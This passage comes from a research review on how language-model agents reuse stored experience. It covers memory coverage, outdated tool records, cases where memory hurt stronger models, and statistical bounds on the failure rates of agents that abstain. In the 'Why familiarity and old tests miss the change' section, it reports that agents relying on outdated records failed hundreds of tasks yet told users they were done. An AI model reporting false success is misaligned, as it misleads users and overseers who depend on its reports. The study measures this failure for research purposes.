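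This raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for EHRAgent, from 50.9% to 51.8% for AgentDriver and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the traffic agent. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule raised EHRAgent's success slightly but reduced AgentDriver's by 3 percentage points and the traffic agent's by 7.6. A plot of individual EHRAgent tasks shows that the deleted records had about the same input similarity as the retained ones but much lower output similarity, so input similarity alone would not have identified them.

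A record's average result is the share of tasks that the agent got right after retrieving it. This comes close to a tested solves relation, and the tasks arrive in the proportions in which they really occur. However, the average doesn't identify which tasks the record helps with. EHRAgent also reads four records at a time, so a good record can get a low average because the agent retrieved it alongside bad ones, or because the tasks were hard.

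Another rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. Combining the two rules cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 248, with a success rate of 42.9%. As with the utility-based deletion of the 1990s, however, an average success rate may not show the loss of a record that is rarely needed but irreplaceable.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a change in the mix of tasks. They sorted the task embeddings into three clusters and gave EHRAgent and AgentDriver the tasks from one cluster after another. Overall, performance stayed close to that of a comparison run without the change, and AgentDriver with strict storage beat it. For EHRAgent, deleting by past results alone did worse than combining the two rules.

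This shows that an agent can adapt when something keeps checking its new runs against known answers. It is weaker evidence of how well the old records covered the new tasks, because the memory soon filled with records from the new cluster. The success rate on the first few tasks after each switch would be the most useful figure, but Xiong and colleagues don't report it separately.

### Moving the task away from the memory

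In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the difference between the stored experience and the new task. Their agent looks for items in a simulated warehouse of about 16 by 30 metres. Its 100 tasks fall into ten types, such as finding one object or visiting two in order. A vision-language model chooses each move based on the camera view, the agent's position and whatever the memory supplies. The stored demonstrations are near-optimal routes calculated by a planner.

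The study compared several forms of memory. Working memory contains only the last six steps of the current run, so it serves as the baseline without past experience. Full-context memory supplies the demonstrated actions with selected images. Episodic memory finds the stored camera view most like the current one and supplies up to six of the expert actions that followed it. A summary describes in words where items and routes are, and semantic memory gives general advice on getting around. The success rates were:

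| Memory | Original start, one demonstration | New start, one demonstration | New start, four demonstrations | New start, four demonstrations, route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory only | 15.2% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| Full-context | 95.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| Episodic | 100.0% | 51.7% | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| Summary | 43.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 17.3% |
| Semantic | 15.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 4.3% |

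Moving the start roughly halved the success rate of the two agents whose memories store actions. The target items were the same, so a similarity score based only on a description of those items would not have changed. The blocked route is even harder to detect in advance, because it can't be inferred from the goal or the starting position. Part of the drop came from the task getting harder, since the agent without past experience also did worse. The agent with episodic memory still completed the task in about 30% of the runs in which it tried to enter a blocked cell.

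Tang and colleagues also kept the test at the original start and changed where the single demonstration had begun:

| Memory | Same start | Same place, facing the other way | Nearby, same aisle | Distant, another aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context | 95.3% | 83.0% | 77.7% | 33.7% |
| Episodic | 100.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 43.0% |
| Summary | 43.0% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

For the two memories that store actions, success falls as the demonstration becomes less like the test, which is the pattern a useful familiarity score should show. Success with the summary doesn't fall, probably because a description of where an item sits is equally true from any starting point. Each form of memory would therefore need its own curve relating success to the distance between demonstration and test.

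A measure of coverage would also have to account for what the task requires. With four demonstrations and a new starting point, episodic memory reached 93% on tasks that involved going back to an object already visited, but only 22% on tasks that ended with a return to the current run's starting point. The demonstrations included the objects but not the new starting point.

In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced half of the relevant demonstrations with ones from other tasks. Success fell for both memories that store actions, partly because the agent had fewer relevant demonstrations. When the replacements passed through the same places as the correct route, episodic retrieval picked them 67% of the time, compared with 46% when they didn't, but average success was no lower. This is possibly because a route recorded for another goal can still be useful for part of the way. If so, a filter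 that rejected records with different goals might remove some useful ones.

These results come from one model in one warehouse, with reasoning turned off. A stronger model might adapt old routes better, so these drops may differ in size for other agents.

### Checking whether a memory applies

*CAVE-Mem* (Li, 2026) used explicit conditions to decide when an agent may apply past experience. The agent answers questions by searching long texts, such as the record of many conversations, and as its past experience it reuses procedures that have improved earlier answers. "Use the latest event" is a good procedure for a question about where someone lives now, but a bad one for a question about where they lived in 2019. Both questions are about the same subject, so similarity is a poor way to tell them apart.

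Li defines the usefulness of an experience e for a question q and a memory M as

Δ = R(A(q, M, e)) − R(A(q, M, ∅)),

where A is the agent's answer and R is its score. This is the score with the experience minus the score without it. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so in use the agent relies on four checks:

1. The procedure suits the kind of text, such as a conversation or a novel.
2. The new answer has the form that the question calls for, such as a place or an exact count.
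3. The new answer stays within the evidence, so it doesn't, for example, shorten a full date to a year.
4. Procedures of the same type improved answers in tests on other conversations.

If any check fails, the agent keeps its original answer. Li calls this abstention, but the agent abstains only from using the experience and still answers every question. An agent that must not act outside its competence would also need a rule for when to stop.

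With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 60.4 on F1 across 1,388 questions from LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. GAM, which searches in a similar way but doesn't reuse experience, scored 54.5, and R2-Mem, which retrieves experience by relevance, scored 53.9. With two smaller models, the system's lead over the best competitor was less than 2 points.

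On other data, the checks allowed very few changes. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, the agent changed 16 of 300 answers and average F1 rose from 38.7 to 39.4, a gain of about 12 points per changed answer. On the shortest version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the agent changed none of the 128 answers. It still scored 2.2 points above the best competitor, so that lead must have come from another part of the system.

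Li reports ablations that add or remove parts of the system, but gives the size of each effect only in charts. The largest early gain on LoCoMo came from the part that chooses between candidate answers. The boundary checks then removed unsuitable changes, another step recovered exact wording lost in summaries, and the final step kept only types of change that had helped elsewhere. Removing checks on the answer's form did the most harm on questions about one or several facts, while checks on time mattered most for questions about time. A threshold that was too loose let in unreliable changes, and one that was too strict blocked useful ones.

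These results support checking more than relevance, but they don't isolate the value of abstaining, because two of the steps that improved scores also generate better answers. Someone also had to design the checks around the ways answers to questions go wrong, so an agent that books travel or edits software would need different ones.

### A different cutoff for each domain

In *MemRL* (2026), memory tended to help more on benchmarks whose tasks were more alike. ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, had a similarity score of 0.518 and gained 17.2 percentage points. Two sets of computing tasks, with scores of 0.390 and 0.308, gained about 10 or 11 points. Hao and colleagues also found that the advantage of using stored runs varied widely between kinds of task. In one of their tests, agents that used only stored runs got 74% on a set of reasoning puzzles, against 35% for agents that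 only generated new strategies. On competition mathematics, the figures were 27% and 23%, a difference of two problems out of 60.

Such averages can help an engineer decide whether a memory is worth building, but the agent still needs a cutoff for individual tasks. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, set one for each domain. Their agent first selects all records whose old question has at least a minimum cosine similarity to the new one. From these, it takes the records with the highest usefulness scores. Each score starts at 0.5 and changes after every use by

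0.2 × contribution × (result − current score),

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a language model estimates the record's contribution on a scale from 0 to 1. If a new record contributes 0.8 to a success, its score rises to 0.58. If it contributes 0.8 to a failure, the score falls to 0.42.

The cutoffs were 0.30 for science, 0.50 for tool use, 0.60 for mathematics and 0.65 for code. A stored task with a similarity of 0.55 therefore qualifies in science and tool use but not in mathematics or code. Cheng and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in the tasks and in how retrieval behaves. For example, coding problems may share so much standard wording that even unrelated ones get fairly high similarity scores.

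For science, Cheng and colleagues give the full search over cutoffs, with accuracy on MMLU-Pro (broad, difficult exam questions) and GPQA (expert-level questions):

| Minimum similarity | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 88.1% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| 0.225 | 88.5% | 58.0% | 79.8% |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| 0.275 | 87.6% | 56.8% | 78.8% |
| 0.30 | 90.2% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| 0.35 | 88.2% | 55.5% | 78.9% |
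| 0.40 | 88.2% | 56.5% | 79.1% |

Accuracy is highest at a cutoff of 0.30 and second highest at 0.20, but the cutoffs in between do worse. If 0.30 marked the point where old experience stops being useful, accuracy should fall off gradually on either side of it. The scores at 0.30 are also the main results that Cheng and colleagues report for the model Qwen3-32B, so they appear to have chosen the cutoff using the test questions, and some of its advantage may be due to chance.

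The cutoffs are also chosen for average performance, and a record that passes can still make the agent do worse. With GPT-5.2, accuracy on tool use was 44.0% with TAME's memory and 48.6% without memory. The other five memory methods compared also did worse than no memory on tool use. The agent can attempt a task without any record, so it may still succeed when no record passes the cutoff.

Embedding similarity is thus a reasonable way to find candidate records within one domain, but a poor substitute for testing whether they work. To convert similarity into a probability of success, an engineer would have to fit it to checked results for each domain and each form of memory. Even then, the estimate would not account for a blocked aisle, or for a wrong answer stored with a matching question.

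### Testing records against tasks

No published study of language-model agents appears to have calculated Smyth's coverage sets or a footprint for an experience memory. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* cites Smyth and Keane's work on deletion but relies on its own quality filter instead. Over 108 retrievals, embedding similarity averaged 0.882, and similarity between old and new code averaged 0.305. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that the agent wasn't simply copying. The high embedding similarity is unsurprising because all the retrieved cases came from the same competition as the new task.

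*The Past Is Prologue* (2026) uses the term "coverage set" for a selection of test tasks. Its system, Janus, looks for tasks that the language model gets right with one version of the memory and wrong with another. This tests the memory as a whole against real outcomes, but it doesn't show which tasks each record can solve.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) comes closest to testing a solves relation. It measures whether a particular memory helps with a particular question, using paired tests with identical filler text. A program writes each memory without seeing the question. Repeating the test over many questions gives a profile of what each memory is useful for, much like a coverage set. Usefulness depended on the pairing of memory and question, and on whether the stored version preserved the details the question needed. The paper makes no claim about agents that act.

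Extending this to an acting agent would be practical if the agent's memory were small. The traffic agent had 82 records left after Xiong and colleagues applied both deletion rules. Testing each record on every other record's task would take 82 × 81 = 6,642 runs, plus 82 runs without any record for comparison. Each run is a single classification with a known answer, but estimating probabilities would require repeated runs.

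However, that agent normally reads three records at once, and there are 88,560 ways to choose three from 82. Leave-one-out testing with real outcomes takes only 82 runs. In each run, the agent attempts one task using the three records that retrieval returns when that task's own record is removed. This estimates how often the agent would succeed on tasks like those in its memory, but it can't show how much each record contributed.

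## Language-model agents: outdated experience, and tasks the model can do without it

Leave-one-out testing with real outcomes measures an agent as it was on the day of the test, with its memory in use. If the world changes afterwards, the agent can fail on a task that closely matches its stored successes. It can also succeed on a task unlike anything in its memory if the language model can do that task unaided. In both cases, memory coverage is a poor guide to the agent's competence.

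### A tool that changes without notice

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for a meeting's participants was "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in another. Other versions differed only in the meaning of a number, so that priority 1 was the highest in one and the lowest in another.

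The services gave no warning when an agent used the old form. They ignored any field they didn't recognise and sent the usual confirmation, so an agent that wrote "attendees" after the change created a meeting with no participants. The agent could still have found the mistake by reading back what the service had stored.

Six language models did the same final tasks under three conditions. They had no experience, or they had completed a similar task on the same version (valid experience), or they had completed it on the other version (outdated experience). Xu and colleagues kept an earlier run only if it had produced the right result, and they ran every change in both directions. The success rates were:

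| What changed, and where the agent could learn of it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number, not explained anywhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

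In the last row, agents without experience had to guess what the number meant, while agents with experience from a valid earlier task did not. After the meaning changed, the same kind of experience led agents to use the old meaning every time.

Where only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run, but across all the tests at most 6% of experienced agents did so. In the tests where the tool's definition or documentation revealed the change, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then checked the stored result succeeded. Of the 184 that used the old form and didn't check, 183 failed. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked after every write and nearly always recovered, so the harm from an outdated record depends partly on whether the agent that reads it checks the result.

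A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the request, raised it to 99% when the documentation contained the answer but had almost no effect when it didn't. An instruction to check the result worked in both settings, with 91% and 69% success respectively, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

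### Four ways of storing the experience

In those tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation and the agent didn't strictly need it. Xu and colleagues then tested requests that did depend on earlier experience. For example, an earlier request might identify two people as the user's review panel, and the final request would ask for a meeting with "my review panel".

They compared four forms of storage: the full conversation, a memory file that the agent wrote for itself, the three entries from that file that best matched the new request, and a reusable script with a note. The success rates were:

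| Storage | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved entries | 10% | 96% | 76% |
| Script and note | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Outdated experience was far better than none here because it still supplied the names. In at least 95% of runs, the agent's first request had the right content, though often in the old form. A record can therefore be partly out of date, and deleting it would also remove the part that is still correct.

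Success with outdated experience fell as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation grew, from 46% with one task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Success with valid experience stayed at 97% or higher. The tests used artificial services with one change at a time, so the results show how the failure happens but not how often agents encounter it in practice.

### Why familiarity and old tests miss the change

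Like the road closure on the line, these changes don't affect a density score based on task descriptions. The final tasks were identical in both conditions, but success was 100% with valid experience and as low as 23% with outdated experience. With outdated experience, success was 20 points lower after ten similar tasks than after one, although ten would give a higher density score. A drift test on the tasks alone wouldn't detect the changes either.

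A coverage set computed from old outcomes also fails to reflect later changes. If an engineer had tested every stored call on every stored task before the change, nearly all the tests would have passed, and the table of results would stay the same after the change until somebody reran the tests.

New outcomes reveal the change only if someone checks them independently. In the tests with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed 348 runs and told the user in 347 of them that the task was done. An agent that stored its own verdicts would record those failures as successes, and its apparent coverage would grow. If it relied on these verdicts, Xiong and colleagues' rule of deleting records with poor results would keep the outdated ones.

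A coverage figure needs a date because stored plans can stop working when tools change. If a plan depends on five tools, and each has a 2% chance per month of changing in a way that breaks the plan, the plan has about a 30% chance of still working after a year (0.98 to the power of 60). An engineer can detect such failures by regularly rerunning a sample of stored tasks and checking the results in the service itself.

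Such tests should use the agent's own records. In Xu and colleagues' study, agents given outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time when it came from the agents' own runs, and 88% when the researchers wrote the earlier run by hand and included a step that checked the result. Agents given the hand-written run copied the check along with the outdated call, so a test with hand-written records could hide most of the problem.

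### What the memory adds

A pure case-based reasoner fails whenever its cases can't solve a problem, so the coverage and competence of the six cases on the line were the same number. Suppose the system now gains a language model that can solve every problem from 0 to 4 unaided. It copies the nearest case if that case is within 1.0 of the problem, and otherwise the model works alone:

| Problems | Share of the line | With the memory | Without it |
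|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.1 and 2.6 to 4.0 | 30% | solves | solves |
| 0 to 0.5 and 2.1 to 2.6 | 10% | fails | solves |
| 4.5 to 5.5 and 7.5 to 8.5 | 20% | solves | fails |
| All others | 40% | fails | fails |

If all problems are equally likely, the system solves 50% with its memory and 40% without it. The coverage of the cases, 36%, matches neither figure. The memory's contribution is the difference between the two success rates, which an engineer can calculate separately for each region r of the problem space:

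value(r) = success rate in r with the memory − success rate in r without it.

The value of the whole memory is the sum of its values in each region, weighted by how often that region's problems arise. On the line, this is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Li's *CAVE-Mem* measured usefulness as the same difference, for one experience and one question.

A memory can cover most problems and still add almost nothing to the success rate. If 90% of problems fall between 1 and 2 and the rest are spread uniformly, the cases cover 94% of problems, but the model could solve most of those without them, so the memory raises success by only one percentage point. If the 90% fall between 6 and 7 instead, coverage is under 4% and the memory again adds one point. If all problems are spread uniformly, deleting the four cases on the left would reduce coverage from 36% to 20% but raise success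 from 50% to 60%, because the model would no longer copy those cases where they don't work.

Whether to let an agent act depends on its success rate with the memory it will use, not on how much the memory improves that rate. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time with or without its memory gains nothing from it but may be safe to use, while one that improves from 5% to 30% gains a lot and still fails most of the time. The improvement matters for deciding whether to attach the memory and where to collect more records.

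### Models that did better without a memory

In Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, the agents fixed bugs in software. They had a store of 300 solved tasks and worked on 99 new ones, each with a label for the most closely related stored run. A program had condensed each old run into a short document on where the fault was, what caused it, and how the agent fixed and checked it. The agent read the retrieved document at the start. In the full system, it also saw the old code edits for one turn if its own attempt failed a test. The success rates for five Claude models were:

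| Model | No memory | Document | Document and old edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that memory helps agents within a middle band of ability and harms the strongest. But the three models that gained were the weakest of the five, so the experiment doesn't show the band's lower limit. Giving the two strongest models the document from the labelled run didn't remove the loss, so retrieval errors can't fully explain it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document distracts a model that would have found the fault by its own reasoning.

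The table shows one run per model, so small differences may be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 without memory solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks in three runs. The drop of eight tasks for Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to chance.

The store held a related run for 97 of the 99 tasks, so coverage would be 98% if measured by counting tasks with a relevant record. Sonnet 4.5 solved only about a quarter of them. Over three runs, or 297 paired attempts, it solved 20 only with the full system and 12 only without it, which gives a value of (20 − 12)/297, or 2.7 percentage points. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is about 1.9 points. Halving that error would take nearly 1,200 pairs, and reaching that precision for each of five task types would take almost 6,000.

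*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) also separates the tasks that a memory gains from those it loses, and calls the losses the memory tax. Its main comparison is with plain retrieval from the raw history, not with having no memory. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversations, all eleven memory systems scored below a two-round version of plain retrieval with each of three models. The models scored under 18% with no history, so this result is evidence against elaborate processing of the history, not against access to it.

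Their tests on agent tasks do include a comparison without memory. The agent used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and the other memories turned past runs into workflows, strategies, insights or skills:

| Tasks | No memory | Two most similar past runs | Four other memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 47.0 to 76.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3 to 44.5 |
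| Mind2Web (websites) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 43.6 to 49.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 11.5 to 20.3 |
| AppWorld (apps) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 10.7 to 22.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 to 78.0 |

On WebShop, every form of memory lowered the score, although the agent had experience from 1,000 earlier shopping tasks. On ALFWorld, retrieving from only 300 earlier tasks raised success by 21 points. The number of stored tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much they help, and memory can lower a small model's performance too.

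Stronger models sometimes benefit from stored experience. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBrew*, gave agents a curated bank of short written skills. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, GPT-4o improved from 46.4% to 88.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 61.8% to 89.6%. These results likely differ from Chen and colleagues' partly because both models are older and household tasks differ from bug fixing. Another likely reason is that SkillBrew tests each skill with the model that will use it and can rewrite or remove harmful ones, while Chen and colleagues' system uses the same documents for every model.

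### Learning when to withhold a hint

An agent could avoid some of these losses by using its memory only where it needs help. In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to decide whether to give the agent a hint and, if so, to write one. The model learned from a collection of earlier hints and generates new ones to suit the task, rather than retrieving records.

During training, the agent attempts each task once without a hint and several times with different hints. The program then calculates

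Δ = result without a hint − average result with a hint,

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, less a small penalty for long hints. This is the value of the hints with the sign reversed. If the agent succeeds without a hint and with two of four hints, Δ is about 0.5, and training makes the model more likely to withhold hints on similar tasks. A single attempt without a hint is a noisy measurement, so the method relies on averaging over many tasks.

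On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 27.1% of tasks without hints, 31.4% with a retrieved hint and 43.1% with Mem-π. Retrieval helped overall, but with retrieved hints the agent failed at least ten tasks that it could solve without them. In one, the user wanted the best storage option for 40 game cards, and the retrieved hint narrowed the search to a "game card case". Mem-π gave no hint for this task, and the agent searched more broadly and succeeded.

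Mem-π withheld its hint on about 71% of the tasks the agent usually solved alone, but on only 13% of the hardest. Wang and colleagues report gains of 1.3 points for the easiest group and 9.7 for the hardest, the largest of any group. These can't be average gains within each group if the overall gain was 16 points, so they may be each group's contribution to the total. In that case, the hardest group may contribute most because it contains the most tasks. The withholding rates are clearer evidence that the model learned roughly where the agent needed help.

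Like *CAVE-Mem*, Mem-π abstains only from using experience and never from the task. When the agent fails both with and without hints, Δ is close to zero, so this training teaches the model almost nothing about when the agent should stop. On the line, the agent fails both ways on 40% of problems.

### Counting signatures and skills

Some developers now report the coverage of an agent's experience as a count. *SpatialBrain* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the layout of scenes in photographs. After each block of questions, the agent stores records of which tools it used and whether they ran properly. Each record has a task signature, which describes the question type by features such as the number of views, the frame of reference and whether the answer is a measurement.

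Over 1,000 questions from the MMSI benchmark, the agent accumulated records for 165 distinct signatures, which referred to 24 distinct skills, all of which the agent had from the start. Over 1,050 questions from MindCube, the counts were only 12 signatures and 10 skills.

The counts don't follow the gains in accuracy. In separate runs, SpatialBrain improved on the unaided model by 3.3 points on MMSI (from 53.8% to 57.1%) and by 20.4 points on MindCube (from 67.2% to 87.6%). These gains don't isolate the effect of experience, because the full system also has tools and a map of the current scene. On MMSI, a control version with a fixed policy for using the tools and map scored 57.4%, slightly more than the version that learned from experience.

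A count of signatures isn't compared with the total number of question types that arise, so 165 could be most of them or a small fraction. It also counts a type that arises every day the same as one that arose once. The records don't show whether the answers were right, because SpatialBrain learns without access to the correct answers.

Having a record for a type of question doesn't mean that the agent will use it, either. A later version of the system, which kept far fewer records, supplied earlier experience for 231 of the 1,000 MMSI questions and 212 of the 1,050 MindCube questions. Zhou, Gong and colleagues say that these figures measure how often experience was delivered, not whether it improved the answers.

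SkillBrew goes further and makes coverage one of the goals when it edits its bank of skills. Hu and colleagues define it as

coverage = average share of retrieval slots filled × share of skills retrieved at least once.

Suppose the toy system, without its language model, has one slot and fills it whenever a case is within 1.0 of the problem. With uniform problems, it uses every case at least once, so the formula gives its acceptance rate, 0.66, although it solves only 36% of the problems. If the test problems all fall between 1 and 2, the slot is always full but only four of the six cases get used, so the score is 0.67. Deleting the two unused cases, at 5.0 and 8.0, would then raise the score to 1, even though no other case can replace them.

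Hu and colleagues supplement this score by replaying tasks with each skill removed and comparing the results. This directly tests each skill's marginal value, but it can underrate skills that duplicate one another, as Smyth and Keane's support cases do. If either of two skills is enough to solve a task, both score zero. Measuring the value of a whole memory therefore requires a test with all of it removed, rather than adding up the scores of its parts.

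Coverage did seem to help as a goal for editing the bank. Success on ALFWorld was 45.8% with usefulness as the only goal, 52.6% with coverage added, and 59.0% with a measure of diversity added as well. The coverage goal discourages filling the bank with skills the agent never retrieves, which is useful for maintenance even though the score can't estimate competence.

To save time, SkillBrew stores the results of its replays and reuses them when the same task and skills come up. It discards them if the language model or its prompt changes, but the scheme, as Hu and colleagues describe it, doesn't record the version of the tools or the environment. If either changed silently, SkillBrew would keep evaluating its skills using results from before the change.

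## What a statistical guarantee of coverage requires

To claim that an agent is qualified to act, an engineer needs an upper limit on its failure rate and a reason to expect the limit to hold for future tasks. A clean record isn't enough, because an agent that fails on one task in ten will still get 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time. Leake and Wilson's sampling test can't establish that limit either, however many problems it draws, because it never checks outcomes.

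Suppose a travel company has an agent that handles bookings and refunds. The company freezes the agent's memory, lets it attempt the next 200 tasks, and has staff check every result. The agent fails 24 tasks, or 12%. The company wants it to act only on tasks close to a stored case and pass the rest to a person. An engineer has to choose a maximum distance to the nearest stored case, then limit the failure rate among the tasks the agent accepts.

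### Bounding the failure rate

The engineer splits the 200 tasks at random into two halves and uses the first half to choose a cutoff of 0.3. In the second half, this cutoff accepts 60 tasks, and the agent fails on 2 of them, or 3.3%. For k failures in m accepted tasks, the 95% upper limit is the value of b that solves

Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(m−j) = 0.05,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks from m. At a failure rate of b, a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For 2 failures in 60 tasks, b is 10.1%, three times the observed rate.

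If no accepted task fails, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = 0.05. To say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted tasks fail, the engineer needs 299 accepted tasks without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. If one fails, the engineer needs 473. With 200 tasks the company can't support a 1% claim, since even with no failures the limit is 1.5%.

In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent completed 65 episodes without handing any decision to a stronger model, and all 65 succeeded. The paper rightly says this is no guarantee. If the episodes were independent, the bound above still allows a true failure rate as high as 4.5%. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) reports no false positives for a coding agent's memory in two runs of 40 replayed events. The bound on the false-positive rate is 3.7% if all 80 events were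 independent, and 7.2% if the second run repeated the events of the first.

### Choosing and testing on the same tasks

The calculation is valid only if the test outcomes played no part in choosing the cutoff. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks at every distance, and an engineer wants to show that the failure rate within some cutoff is below 10%. The bound supports that claim if the agent succeeds on all 29 of the closest tasks, which happens by luck 4.7% of the time. But the engineer could also try the 46 closest tasks with at most one failure, the 61 closest with at most two, and so on up to the 103 closest with at most five. Each of these six tests alone would wrongly support the claim less than 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 12%.

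Holding out half of the tasks avoids this but leaves fewer for each purpose. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposed a method that uses all the tasks for both. It searches for a cutoff by repeated halving, which takes at most eight tests with 200 tasks, and allows each test an eighth of the 5% chance of error. If the search settles on a cutoff that accepts 120 of the 200 tasks, with 4 failures, the limit is 9.9%. Holding out half gives 10.1%, so neither approach has a clear advantage here.

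An experiment on CIFAR-10 used about 5,000 images to choose the cutoff and set a maximum error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence. The resulting classifier accepted 79% of separate test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. However, the proof sketch treats each cutoff as fixed in advance, although the search picks later cutoffs based on earlier results.

Fixed-sequence testing, which several recent systems use, avoids that difficulty. The engineer lists the cutoffs before looking at the test outcomes, usually with the strictest first. The program tests each one in order at the full 5%, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last cutoff that passed. It doesn't need to divide the 5% among the cutoffs, because it can choose a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on the list passes. But the first cutoff can't be too strict. Showing a failure rate below 5% takes at least 59 accepted tasks, so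 a first cutoff that accepts only 40 is certain to fail and end the search.

### Controlling the average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, took a different approach, which controls an average. For an agent that can abstain, let the loss be 1 if the agent accepts a task and fails, and 0 otherwise. Their rule then picks the loosest cutoff for which

(accepted failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

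where n is the number of logged tasks and α is the target. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the agent accepts the next task and fails.

With 200 tasks and a target of 5%, the rule allows nine failures among the tasks the agent accepts. If the cutoff that gives nine failures accepts 150 tasks, the agent fails on 6% of the tasks it accepts. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the 5% is a share of all incoming tasks. An agent that accepted a fifth of its tasks and failed on a quarter of those would also meet the target.

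*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss in a guard for agents that operate phones. The paper describes a target of 1% as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But its formula divides by all proposed actions, so if the guard lets half of them through, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

The guarantee is also weaker because it holds on average over the logs the engineer might have collected, so a particular log can produce a worse cutoff. In an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on finding polyps in medical images, the target loss was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the loss must have exceeded 10% on many of the splits. Because of these two differences, the method can work towards a 1% target with only 200 tasks, while the binomial bound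 needs at least 299.

The rule can't use the failure rate among accepted tasks directly as its loss, because it requires a loss that never falls as the cutoff loosens, and this rate can fall. For example, if the agent fails on the closest task and succeeds on the next nine, the rate drops from 100% to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a loss that can fall, the true average can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose result hardly changes when one record in the data changes. Fixed-sequence testing is a more direct way to keep an agent's failure rate on accepted tasks below a limit.

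### What counts as one task

Both approaches depend on how the engineer counts. The steps of a single run aren't independent, since one early mistake can spoil the next ten actions. In a simulation of tool-using agents, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, therefore kept one random step from each of 40,000 runs. They bounded the average harm among the steps that the agent executed directly by adding a margin to the observed average:

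margin = √(ln(K/δ) / (2m)),

where K is the number of cutoffs tried, δ is the allowed chance of error, and m is the number of accepted records. With 20 cutoffs and a δ of 10%, the margin was about one percentage point. The method couldn't certify any target below 1.4%, although the true average was under 0.5%. For 200 accepted tasks, the margin would be 11.5 points. The formula is simple and works for losses between 0 and 1, but the binomial bound is much tighter for plain success and failure.

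Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, used whole tasks as their units. They certified rules for when an agent may shorten or delete records of its earlier failures during a run. A task counted as harmed if any of the chosen edits lowered the agent's measured success. The rule had to keep harmed tasks below 20% at 97.5% confidence, so it could pass with at most 5 harmed tasks out of 58 for one model and 1 out of 30 for another. On 40 new tasks with the first model, the certified rule harmed 2.5%, while always shortening the record harmed 37.5%. But their tests made one edit at a time, so the certificate doesn't extend to an agent that edits its records repeatedly.

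The travel company froze its agent's memory for a similar reason. If the agent had stored each task during the test, the 200 results would have come from 200 slightly different systems. The limit of 10.1% applies to the frozen version, and the engineer would have to repeat the test after adding new records.

### Kinds of task the agent has never met

The failure rate doesn't show how often the agent will meet something entirely new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this type of question at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

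number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

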